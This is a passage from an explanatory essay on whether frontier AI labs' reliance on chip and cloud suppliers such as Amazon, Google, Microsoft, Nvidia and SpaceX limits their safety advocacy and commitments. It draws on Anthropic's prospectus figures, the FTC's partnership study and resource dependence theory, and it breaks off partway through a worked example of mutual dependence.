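# Does dependence on chip and cloud suppliers limit what frontier AI labs say and do about safety?

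## How frontier labs get their chips and cloud capacity

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The main ones outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving it to customers can take still more chips. People in the industry use "compute" to mean the chips, the data centres that house them and the time the chips run.

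Few labs own all the compute they use. Labs buy chips or rent cloud capacity from suppliers, and only a handful of suppliers are large enough to meet their needs. Nvidia leads in chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, and all three also own shares in labs and train their own models.

Frontier labs lobby governments about the risks of AI and make promises about how they will handle their own models. Some of the policies they might ask for would cost their suppliers money. Nvidia loses sales when governments tighten export controls, the rules on which chips, equipment or models companies may sell or make available abroad. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud companies to identify their large customers and report some of them. This raises the worry that a lab may hold back on safety for fear of upsetting its suppliers. Assessing that worry requires knowing who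 sells what to whom, and on what terms.

### From lithography machines to labs

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) buys those machines and makes chips that other companies design. It mounts the processors beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 how much of its capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory makers, most of them in East Asia, as Chen reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (2026).

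Nvidia and AMD design and sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games but also suit the large matrix multiplications in AI models. Google designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with help from the chip company Broadcom. Amazon designs one called Trainium. TSMC makes the main processors for all four designers, so a lab that buys from several of them still relies on one manufacturer.

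Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent them out. The biggest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Younger, smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, often called neoclouds, mostly rent out Nvidia chips. Buyers and sellers measure the largest deals in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a big nuclear reactor.

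AI labs are at the end of the supply chain, and some depend on outside suppliers more than others. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models. Meta builds its own data centres but fills them largely with other companies' chips. OpenAI and Anthropic started without their own chips or data centres, and they buy most of their compute from companies that compete with them.

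### Why a lab cannot change chips overnight

Supplier dependence is how much a lab would lose if a supplier withheld, delayed or repriced compute, given what the lab could get elsewhere. A lab that could move all its computing to another supplier in a week would hardly depend on the first one, however large the contract.

No lab can switch suppliers in a week, partly because suppliers have usually sold large blocks of capacity long before the chips arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

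The other obstacle is software. Engineers write a model in a general framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler turns that code into instructions for a particular chip. For the operations that need the most computation, they usually write kernels, small routines tuned by hand to one chip's memory and arithmetic units. Nvidia has developed its programming platform, CUDA, since 2007, and much AI code is written for it. TPUs use a different compiler, XLA, and Trainium uses Amazon's Neuron software. A kernel written for one of these chips is of little use on another.

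Hardware also shapes the design of the model. Many TPUs multiply matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 units. If a layer is 130 numbers wide, the compiler pads it to 256, and nearly half of the work goes on padding, so designers choose widths that are multiples of 128. They also decide how to split a model across thousands of chips based on each chip's memory and how the chips are wired together, both of which vary by maker. Moving a training run to new hardware is harder than serving a finished model on it, because engineers have to redo the split, the kernels and the checks on numerical accuracy while expensive chips sit idle.

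Even an experienced lab can make mistakes when it runs its models on several kinds of chip. In September 2025, Anthropic's engineers published an account of faults that had lowered the quality of its Claude models, which it ran on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. One fault, in the TPU compiler, sometimes made a routine that picks out the most probable next words return the wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. This bug did not affect users whose requests ran on other chips.

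Anthropic has nonetheless gone further than most in making its chips interchangeable. Its software assigns work across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) that the company says this software took "years of significant investment to build", so a lab starting today would need years to build its own.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what it would cost a lab to replace a compute supplier quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts compute at 58 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company went from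 an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. A rich lab can evidently find several billion dollars' worth of capacity at short notice if it pays a premium, but it is much more doubtful that it could replace Google or Amazon that way.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has publicly disclosed the most about such dealings because it had to publish a prospectus, known as a Form S-1, to sell shares on the Nasdaq. It filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026 and then amended it. Its shares were listed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

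The October version of Anthropic's S-1 left the total for compute commitments blank, so readers added up the parts. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the total at up to $750 billion including chip leases, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion.

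About $213.8 billion of this is in arrangements that someone can still terminate or that depend on a condition, such as a data-centre builder getting a loan, as Cape Fear Advisors noted.

Anthropic's firmest commitments for cloud capacity are take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. The contracts run to 2033 with Google and Microsoft and to 2036 with Amazon. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it may cancel the parts of the Microsoft deal that cover undelivered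 capacity.

Anthropic also buys capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns Anthropic's direct rival xAI. SpaceX's prospectus lists a first agreement at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Later deals raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter was about $3.3 billion a month. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Of all the large suppliers in the prospectus, SpaceX has the clearest right to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop this capacity first, once cheaper long-term supply arrives.

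That cheaper supply is to come partly from Anthropic Direct, a programme under which the company leases chips and places them in data centres that partners build and manage for it. The central partner is Broadcom, whose equipment leases to Anthropic total $161.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Broadcom has also agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later, at 9% interest a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic can never draw that money as cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Separately, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

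Demand for Anthropic's coding products surprised the company, and it signed $517 billion of compute deals in under a year, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

### Suppliers as owners, lenders and rivals

Several of these suppliers also invest in Anthropic. Amazon put in about $8 billion from 2023 onwards, and Google held roughly 14% of the company according to court documents, as Nolan reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Both bought more in spring 2026, Google about $10 billion of preferred shares and Amazon about $5 billion. In late 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Agreements with Anthropic cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though Zinner points out that each investor can waive its own cap.

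Google will provide up to another $20 billion through 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain terms in its other compute agreements, though Google may defer the part that depends on revenue. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can see what kind of conditions apply but not how hard they are to meet.

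Anthropic's suppliers generally have no vote in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, Class N, that carries no votes except where the law requires them, and whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders together 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board through another class of stock. Anthropic kept this structure in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two days before trading began. Amazon therefore cannot vote out a chief executive whose politics it dislikes. Any leverage it has over Anthropic comes from compute, finance and sales, since Anthropic pays fees to cloud companies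 on nearly half of its revenue.

In the risk factors section of its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run AI businesses of their own and could put those first when they allot capacity. They could also learn enough about Anthropic's business to shape their competitive strategies, Forlini reported. Risk factors cover anything a shareholder might later sue over, so these warnings show that Anthropic thinks the danger is real enough to name, but not that a supplier has acted on it.

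By revenue, some suppliers depend on Anthropic far more than others. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides the yearly value of each contract by the supplier's total revenue. Anthropic's business comes to about 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely affect Amazon's sales, but it would affect Amazon's investment in the company. Amazon values its shares and notes in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

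Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic, and by Rijo's count, up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia GPUs. But Nvidia supplies those GPUs through cloud companies, so any pressure it applied would have to go through those companies, which have their own interests.

### OpenAI and the others

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The exclusivity ended in January 2025, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, which gave it the first chance to supply any new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI promised in return to buy $250 billion of Azure services. By then OpenAI had also signed deals with Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Within a week of the October agreement, it added Amazon, the largest backer of its closest competitor, Anthropic.

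Figures for OpenAI are harder to establish because the company has not yet gone public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that its listing was expected in 2027. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which included letters of intent as well as contracts. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. This figure is more comparable to Anthropic's $451.6 billion over the same period, although OpenAI's figure is planned spending and Anthropic's is the total of its signed agreements.

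OpenAI's deal with AMD reverses the usual pattern, in which the supplier owns part of the lab. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it buys and installs the chips. If OpenAI acquires the shares, it would share in AMD's losses from any rule that cut AMD's chip sales.

The main deals are below. The sums come from company announcements, except where press reports are noted. Anthropic's entries are the most complete, for the reason given earlier.

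| Date | Supplier and hardware | Sum or size | Supplier's other ties to the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Jul 2019 | Microsoft: Azure cloud | $1bn investment | Investor; exclusive cloud; later a rival |
| Jan 2023 | Microsoft: Azure cloud | Press reports: $10bn investment | Exclusivity continues |
| Jan 2025 | Oracle, SoftBank and others: the Stargate data-centre venture | Plan for $500bn over four years | Microsoft's exclusivity shrinks to a right of first refusal |
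| Sep 2025 | Oracle: cloud capacity | Press reports: $300bn over about five years | Partner in Stargate |
| Sep 2025 | Nvidia: GPUs | At least 10 GW (letter of intent) | Investment of up to $100bn proposed |
| Oct 2025 | AMD: GPUs | 6 GW | OpenAI may acquire up to 160m AMD shares |
| Oct 2025 | Broadcom: chips of OpenAI's own design | 10 GW | None announced |
| Oct 2025 | Microsoft: Azure cloud | $250bn | Stake of about 27%; right of first refusal ends |
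| Nov 2025 | Amazon: Nvidia GPUs on AWS | $38bn over seven years | Rival; investor in Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Amazon: more AWS capacity, including Trainium | A further $100bn over eight years | Amazon to invest up to $50bn; Nvidia to invest $30bn |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Feb 2023 | Google: cloud, including TPUs | Not published | Investor; rival; "preferred", not exclusive |
| Sep 2023, Nov 2024 | Amazon: AWS, Trainium | $8bn of investment in all | Investor; rival; main cloud, not exclusive |
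| Oct 2025 | Google: up to one million TPUs | "Tens of billions of dollars" | As above |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft: Nvidia GPUs on Azure | $30bn; at least $44.9bn in the prospectus | Microsoft and Nvidia invest; Microsoft is a rival |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon: up to 5 GW of Trainium | Over $100bn in ten years; at least $110.0bn in the prospectus | Amazon buys a further $5bn of shares |
| Apr 2026 | Google and Broadcom: about 3.5 GW of TPUs | Google cloud minimum $121.3bn by November; Broadcom leases $161.2bn | Google buys about $10bn of shares; Broadcom lends for rent |
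| May–Oct 2026 | SpaceX: Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5bn | Owner of a rival lab, xAI |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | |
| Throughout | Google: TPUs | Internal | Parent company |
| **Meta** | | | |
| 2024 | Nvidia: GPUs for Meta's own data centres | 350,000 H100 chips planned by year's end | None announced |
| Aug 2025 | Google: cloud | Press reports: over $10bn in six years | Rival |
| Sep 2025 | CoreWeave: Nvidia GPUs | Up to $14.2bn through 2031 | None announced |
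| Feb 2026 | Nvidia and AMD: GPUs | Millions of Nvidia chips; up to 6 GW from AMD | Meta may acquire up to 160m AMD shares |
| **xAI** | | | |
| 2024 | Nvidia: GPUs for xAI's Memphis data centre | 100,000 H100 chips at first | Nvidia and AMD invest in December 2024 |
| Feb 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Share exchange | Parent company; sells compute to Anthropic from May |

The gigawatt figures for Anthropic's April 2026 deals come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

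Almost none of the frontier labs' supply deals are still exclusive. OpenAI had one cloud provider in 2019, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each buying from at least six suppliers. But the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how easily a lab can switch, because much of this capacity runs on Nvidia chips regardless of which cloud company rents it out.

### Advocacy, commitments and the question

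A lab acts on safety in two ways, and a supplier might affect only one of them. One is safety advocacy, which covers the lab's public or recorded efforts to shape policy on AI risk through submissions to governments, endorsements of bills, open letters, lobbying and political spending. An example is Anthropic's endorsement in September 2025 of SB 53, a California bill that obliges large developers to publish their safety plans.

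A safety commitment is a lab's promise about its own conduct, such as delaying a model that fails a test or securing its model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of such promises, with stricter safeguards as its models grow more capable. In November 2026, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" a policy threshold concerning AI that dramatically speeds up progress, according to Rijo's article on the third quarter. Keeping a promise like that may cost money that the lab has already pledged to its suppliers. An endorsement costs the lab little directly, but it may annoy those suppliers.

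A lab may stay quiet about a rule its supplier opposes for different reasons. The supplier may have used leverage, which is its ability to change the lab's conduct through a spoken or unspoken threat to its compute supply. The lab may have censored itself, staying silent or softening its words to avoid displeasing the supplier even though nobody threatened it. Or the two may have a shared interest, meaning the lab would have reason to hold the same position even if it bought its chips elsewhere. For example, a lab that sells models through the cloud has its own reasons to dislike rules on cloud companies. Outsiders see the same silence in each case, so they need evidence about timing, what the lab said when it used different hardware, and what suppliers have actually done to tell the explanations apart.

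The contracts show that OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on suppliers, several of which are also their investors and rivals. It is unclear whether that dependence limits which safety policies the labs will publicly support and which safety commitments they keep.

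## The case that dependence constrains labs

People who think suppliers constrain labs argue that a company will try not to displease a supplier it cannot operate without, even if no one has made a threat. Sociologists have worked on this idea since the 1960s, mostly under the name of resource dependence theory.

### Resource dependence theory

Pfeffer and Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that outside pressures explain much of what an organisation does. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, how far an organisation yields to an outsider depends on how important the outsider's resource is, how much discretion the outsider has over who gets it, and how concentrated control of it is. If one or two companies control the whole supply, the organisation will struggle to replace any supply it loses.

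Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace the underlying account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that A has power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two parties can have this power over each other. General Motors depended on Fisher Body because few others could make car bodies in volume, and Fisher depended on General Motors as its main buyer. A large lab may have similar power over its suppliers.

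Managers can also try to reduce their organisation's dependence. Davis and Cobb rank the usual methods by how much freedom the organisation gives up. It gives up the least by keeping other suppliers, and progressively more by joining an association, forming an alliance, giving the supplier a board seat and merging with it.

Compute easily meets the importance condition. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the ties among 25 companies in the AI supply chain and tentatively concluded that labs formed partnerships with cloud companies partly because they needed compute for large training runs.

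A supplier's discretion depends on its contract. Amazon has promised Anthropic capacity until 2036 and cannot lawfully withdraw it just because it dislikes a policy paper, but SpaceX will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice. Every supplier can also choose who gets its unsold capacity, which matters more when chips are scarce. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, saw internal documents in which one cloud company complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that a cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups.

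A lab's ability to replace lost compute depends on how much it loses and how quickly. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Anthropic is better placed because it has spread its compute over several suppliers. But an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. Even if a lab has five suppliers, none of them may have a spare gigawatt this year.

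The theory fits compute fairly well, but the evidence for it is patchy. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the companies in them. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, although American law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. Their industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug companies with paint makers. Much of the early evidence also concerned mergers, joint ventures and boards rather than what companies tell legislatures. Pfeffer himself worried in 2003 that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor", and Wry took up that worry in *More than a Metaphor* (2013). The theory gives a reason to expect pressure on labs, but no way to calculate how strong that pressure is.

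### How a supplier could change what a lab does

The bluntest thing a supplier could do is threaten to cut off a lab's computing capacity unless the lab stops supporting a bill. It would probably make the threat in a call or a meeting, so outsiders would learn of it only through a leak, a whistleblower or documents that a court or regulator forced the companies to hand over. Carrying out the threat would be easier to detect, because a listed American company generally has to disclose within four business days that a major contract has ended early.

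A supplier could also punish a lab without cancelling anything, by delivering chips late, giving a rival the better data centres or offering a smaller discount at renewal. The signs would be deliveries later than agreed and prices higher than similar customers pay, but both are hard to interpret. The FTC found that some labs' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, but it did not study what other customers had negotiated privately, so it could not tell whether the labs had an unusually good deal. Chips also arrive late for many innocent reasons. Convincing evidence would be a lab's terms getting worse soon after it did something its supplier opposed, while other customers' terms stayed the same.

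Suppliers that invest in a lab may get formal rights over it, such as a board seat, a veto or advance notice of important decisions. This is the best documented form of supplier influence, because companies write these rights into charters and contracts, and a company that sells shares to the public has to publish the most important of these documents. Companies rarely release the minutes and letters that would show how an investor used its rights. Formal rights probably give suppliers little influence at Anthropic, since its suppliers generally have no votes, though Google might also be able to apply pressure through the conditions attached to further investment.

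A lab can censor itself without the supplier doing anything. Someone on its policy team might leave a recommendation out of a submission because a cloud partner would hate it, and nobody at the cloud company would know. The only direct evidence would be earlier drafts, internal messages and the memories of former staff. Outsiders can instead check whether a lab speaks freely about rules that cost its suppliers nothing, avoids rules that would cost them money, and softens its position after signing a deal. A lab that shares its suppliers' interests can show much of the same pattern, so a change that follows a new contract is better evidence of self-censorship than a long silence.

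Finally, suppliers and labs can lobby together through trade associations. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Two of the experts, both at European think tanks, said that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions. A congressional staffer told the researchers that associations generally lobby against any rules on general-purpose AI. A lab can therefore say nothing about a bill while an association it helps fund opposes it. Membership lists, letters to legislators and lobbying reports make this easy to document, but they do not show which members pushed for the position. Cases where a lab publicly contradicts its association or leaves it are more informative.

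### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over documents for a study, which it can do without pursuing a case against them. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the FTC's count, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025. To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a particular term.

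At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. One person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff saw these rights as a possible way for cloud companies to influence labs, but noted that the companies had used them to varying degrees.

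Some contracts, including Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI at the time, also restricted how a lab could work with other companies. At least one lab had to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first. That could matter for safety because a lab might want to try a risky model on a small group of its own customers, whom it can watch closely, before a cloud company offers it to thousands of businesses.

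The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. At least one cloud company said publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked.

One cloud company reasoned internally that if its partner could not pay, it could resell the data centre capacity it had built or use it for its own work. A lab that lost the same capacity might have to stop training a model. If the company was right, it had less to lose from a break than the lab did, at least on the data centres, and this would have given it leverage, though a break would still have put its investment at risk.

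The suppliers also learned a great deal about the labs. One tracked its partner's revenue weekly, and another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. A supplier that knows how much compute a lab will need next year also knows when a dispute would hurt the lab most.

Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but called its section on possible implications speculation, because the staff had looked at only three partnerships, and briefly (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). That section includes the discussion of how hard it is for labs to switch suppliers. Their objection doesn't affect the study's description of the contracts, but some of those terms have since changed, most obviously Microsoft's exclusivity. The FTC was also studying competition rather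 than politics. Its documents show that suppliers had ways to influence labs, but not whether any supplier used them to change a lab's position on a law.

### Would funders back a lab that put safety first?

Some advocates of AI regulation make a broader argument that dependence constrains labs even when no supplier threatens them. They say a lab must stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, because there it can study the newest models and attract the best researchers. Only big technology companies and large investors can afford to keep it there, and they expect a return. If Microsoft, for example, believed that a lab might refuse on ethical grounds to release a model that had cost billions of dollars to train, Microsoft would do better to fund a less scrupulous lab or build its own models. A lab that wants compute therefore has to behave as though profit comes first or fall behind.

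These advocates expect unusual ownership structures to give way when funders object, and voluntary safety promises to last only until they become expensive. They think governments should treat labs' policy staff as corporate lobbyists, because a company will not keep paying people to propose rules that hurt it, and the staff will avoid such proposals without being told. They make an exception for technical safety research, since a more reliable model is usually a better product. Their favourite example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon took him back after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff.

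The argument is strongest as an explanation of which labs get funded. Even if every lab's founders were sincere, funders could still end up funding the labs that suited them. The argument is weaker on the law. Some proponents suggest that a listed company might breach its duty to shareholders by funding a lab that puts safety first, but American courts give directors wide latitude over such business decisions.

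Anthropic does not fit the argument well. Its trustees elect most of its board, and it endorsed SB 53, yet Amazon and Google both bought more of its shares afterwards. Evidently a lab can show its interest in safety and still get compute. Proponents can reply that an endorsement costs funders little and that the real test comes when a lab holds back a profitable model. This is fair, but it narrows the claim from everything a lab says about safety to the few decisions that would cost its funders a lot of money.

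A lab that owned all its chips would still want profits and face competitors. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, noted that competition may push companies to release models sooner and spend less on safety research, while a more concentrated market might let them take more account of the risks. They also warned that concentration could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. If competition is the main problem, freeing labs from their suppliers would not solve it. A supplier's influence is easier to detect where its interests conflict with the lab's own profits. Limits on chip exports to China, for example, cost Nvidia sales but may help an American lab by slowing its Chinese competitors.

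### Research on corporate influence over AI policy

Researchers have studied AI companies' influence on governments much more than suppliers' influence on labs. The research on governments is indirectly relevant here because it shows which kinds of influence are common and which can be detected from public records.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They excluded anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as an important way for companies to influence policy, and experts in 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, but most did not think companies had already captured American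 AI policy.

Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. If that is true of labs, their published statements overstate their safety advocacy, and a supplier's influence could be greatest in unrecorded meetings. But 17 interviews can only show what informed people believe. Many of these experts were also describing the industry as a whole, so their claims may not hold for any particular lab.

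In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 methods companies can use to capture regulation. They searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for these methods and found 249 instances. Two of the methods, threatening competitors economically and recruiting smaller firms to oppose a policy, involve pressure on other companies. Neither was among the ten found most often, which were mostly ways of shaping public debate, influencing officials directly or getting round existing law.

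That is weak evidence against supplier pressure, because reporters seldom learn what one company says privately to another. The labels also required much judgement. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single method until they discussed it. The researchers chose some articles because they were about capture, and they state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

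Public comments are a third source. US federal agencies invite them on proposed rules and publish most of them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They used language models to identify and classify the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little sign that comments alone let companies capture regulators in this way.

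Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching what a group wanted does not prove that the group captured the regulator. Similarly, if a lab and its supplier file similar comments, that does not prove that the supplier influenced the lab.

### Leverage that nobody sees

The main objection to the case is that it relies on a power nobody has seen suppliers use. If suppliers never threaten labs or withhold chips over a policy dispute, that could mean either that their leverage is so strong they never need to use it or that they have none.

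Defenders of the case reply that a lab that knows what its supplier wants will stay within bounds, so the supplier has no need to threaten it or act. They can add that outsiders see very little of these relationships. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025), which maps the industry from public sources, reports that confidentiality clauses hide many contract terms and that companies disclose different things about the same deal in press releases and official filings.

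The strength of this reply depends on how often strong leverage would stay hidden. Suppose someone starts out thinking strong leverage and no leverage are equally likely. If strong leverage would stay hidden nine times out of ten, finding no threat on record should lower their estimate of strong leverage only from 50% to about 47%. If it would stay hidden one time in five, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The actual rate at which it would stay hidden is unknown, but it should drop as more labs go public, fight lawsuits and lose staff who are free to talk.

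The reply gives a reason not to reject the case for lack of evidence, but the case still needs evidence, so its defenders need to make predictions that could fail. If fear of suppliers shapes what labs say, labs should say least about the rules that would cost their suppliers most, and they should speak more freely once they can buy elsewhere. If a lab attacks the policy its supplier cares about most and still receives chips, that is evidence against strong leverage on that issue. Anyone who answers that the lab would have gone even further without that dependence has to say what evidence would change their mind.

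## The case that it constrains them little, or only on some questions

Contracts between a lab and its suppliers bind both sides. Amazon would damage its own investment if it cut off Anthropic, and Google might well pick up the lost orders. If suppliers would lose too much by breaking with a lab, they have little leverage over it, and something else must explain labs' positions on safety. Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, but lawyers, financial analysts and one of Anthropic's fiercest critics have each made part of it.

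### Suppliers need the labs too

*Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, compares OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. It concludes that both pairs would find it hard to separate. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and to build OpenAI's models into its own products. Amazon has no comparable rights over Claude, and mainly distributes it and supplies the computing. The firm calls Anthropic's position "managed dependence" because Anthropic has avoided committing to one supplier, even though its engineers tune its models closely to its partners' chips.

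Amazon has a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than from its advertising business. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic are worth about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue. If a quarrel with Anthropic reduced their value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than Anthropic has promised to spend with it over two average years. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) projects that Amazon and Google will together own about 28.4% of Anthropic after its listing.

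Some of the smaller suppliers could hardly survive a break with Anthropic, and they have much more to lose from one than Anthropic does. Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year, and its contract with Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, comes to 39% of Akamai's revenue.

Suppliers also compete with one another. Amazon and Google both want labs to use their chips instead of Nvidia's, and a lab that can run its models on either can bargain with one by threatening to switch to the other. Neural Foundry's *Davos was the tell*, a newsletter article, argues that having both kinds of chip gives Anthropic "genuine bargaining power". This power is weaker in a shortage, when Google may want Anthropic's business but lack the capacity to serve it.

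### What each side would lose from a break

A made-up example shows how mutual dependence affects a supplier's leverage. Suppose a lab pays a cloud company $10 billion a year for computing and earns $20 billion from the models it runs there. The lab is worth $300 billion, and the cloud company owns 10% of it. After a dispute, the cloud company cuts the lab off for a year.

The lab replaces 40% of the capacity elsewhere, at prices 50% higher. It loses $12 billion in sales, saves $6 billion in rent, and pays an extra $2 billion for the replacement. The cloud company rents 80% of the idle capacity to other customers. The quarrel also reduces the lab's value by 10%, so the cloud company's stake in the lab falls from $30 billion to $27 billion.

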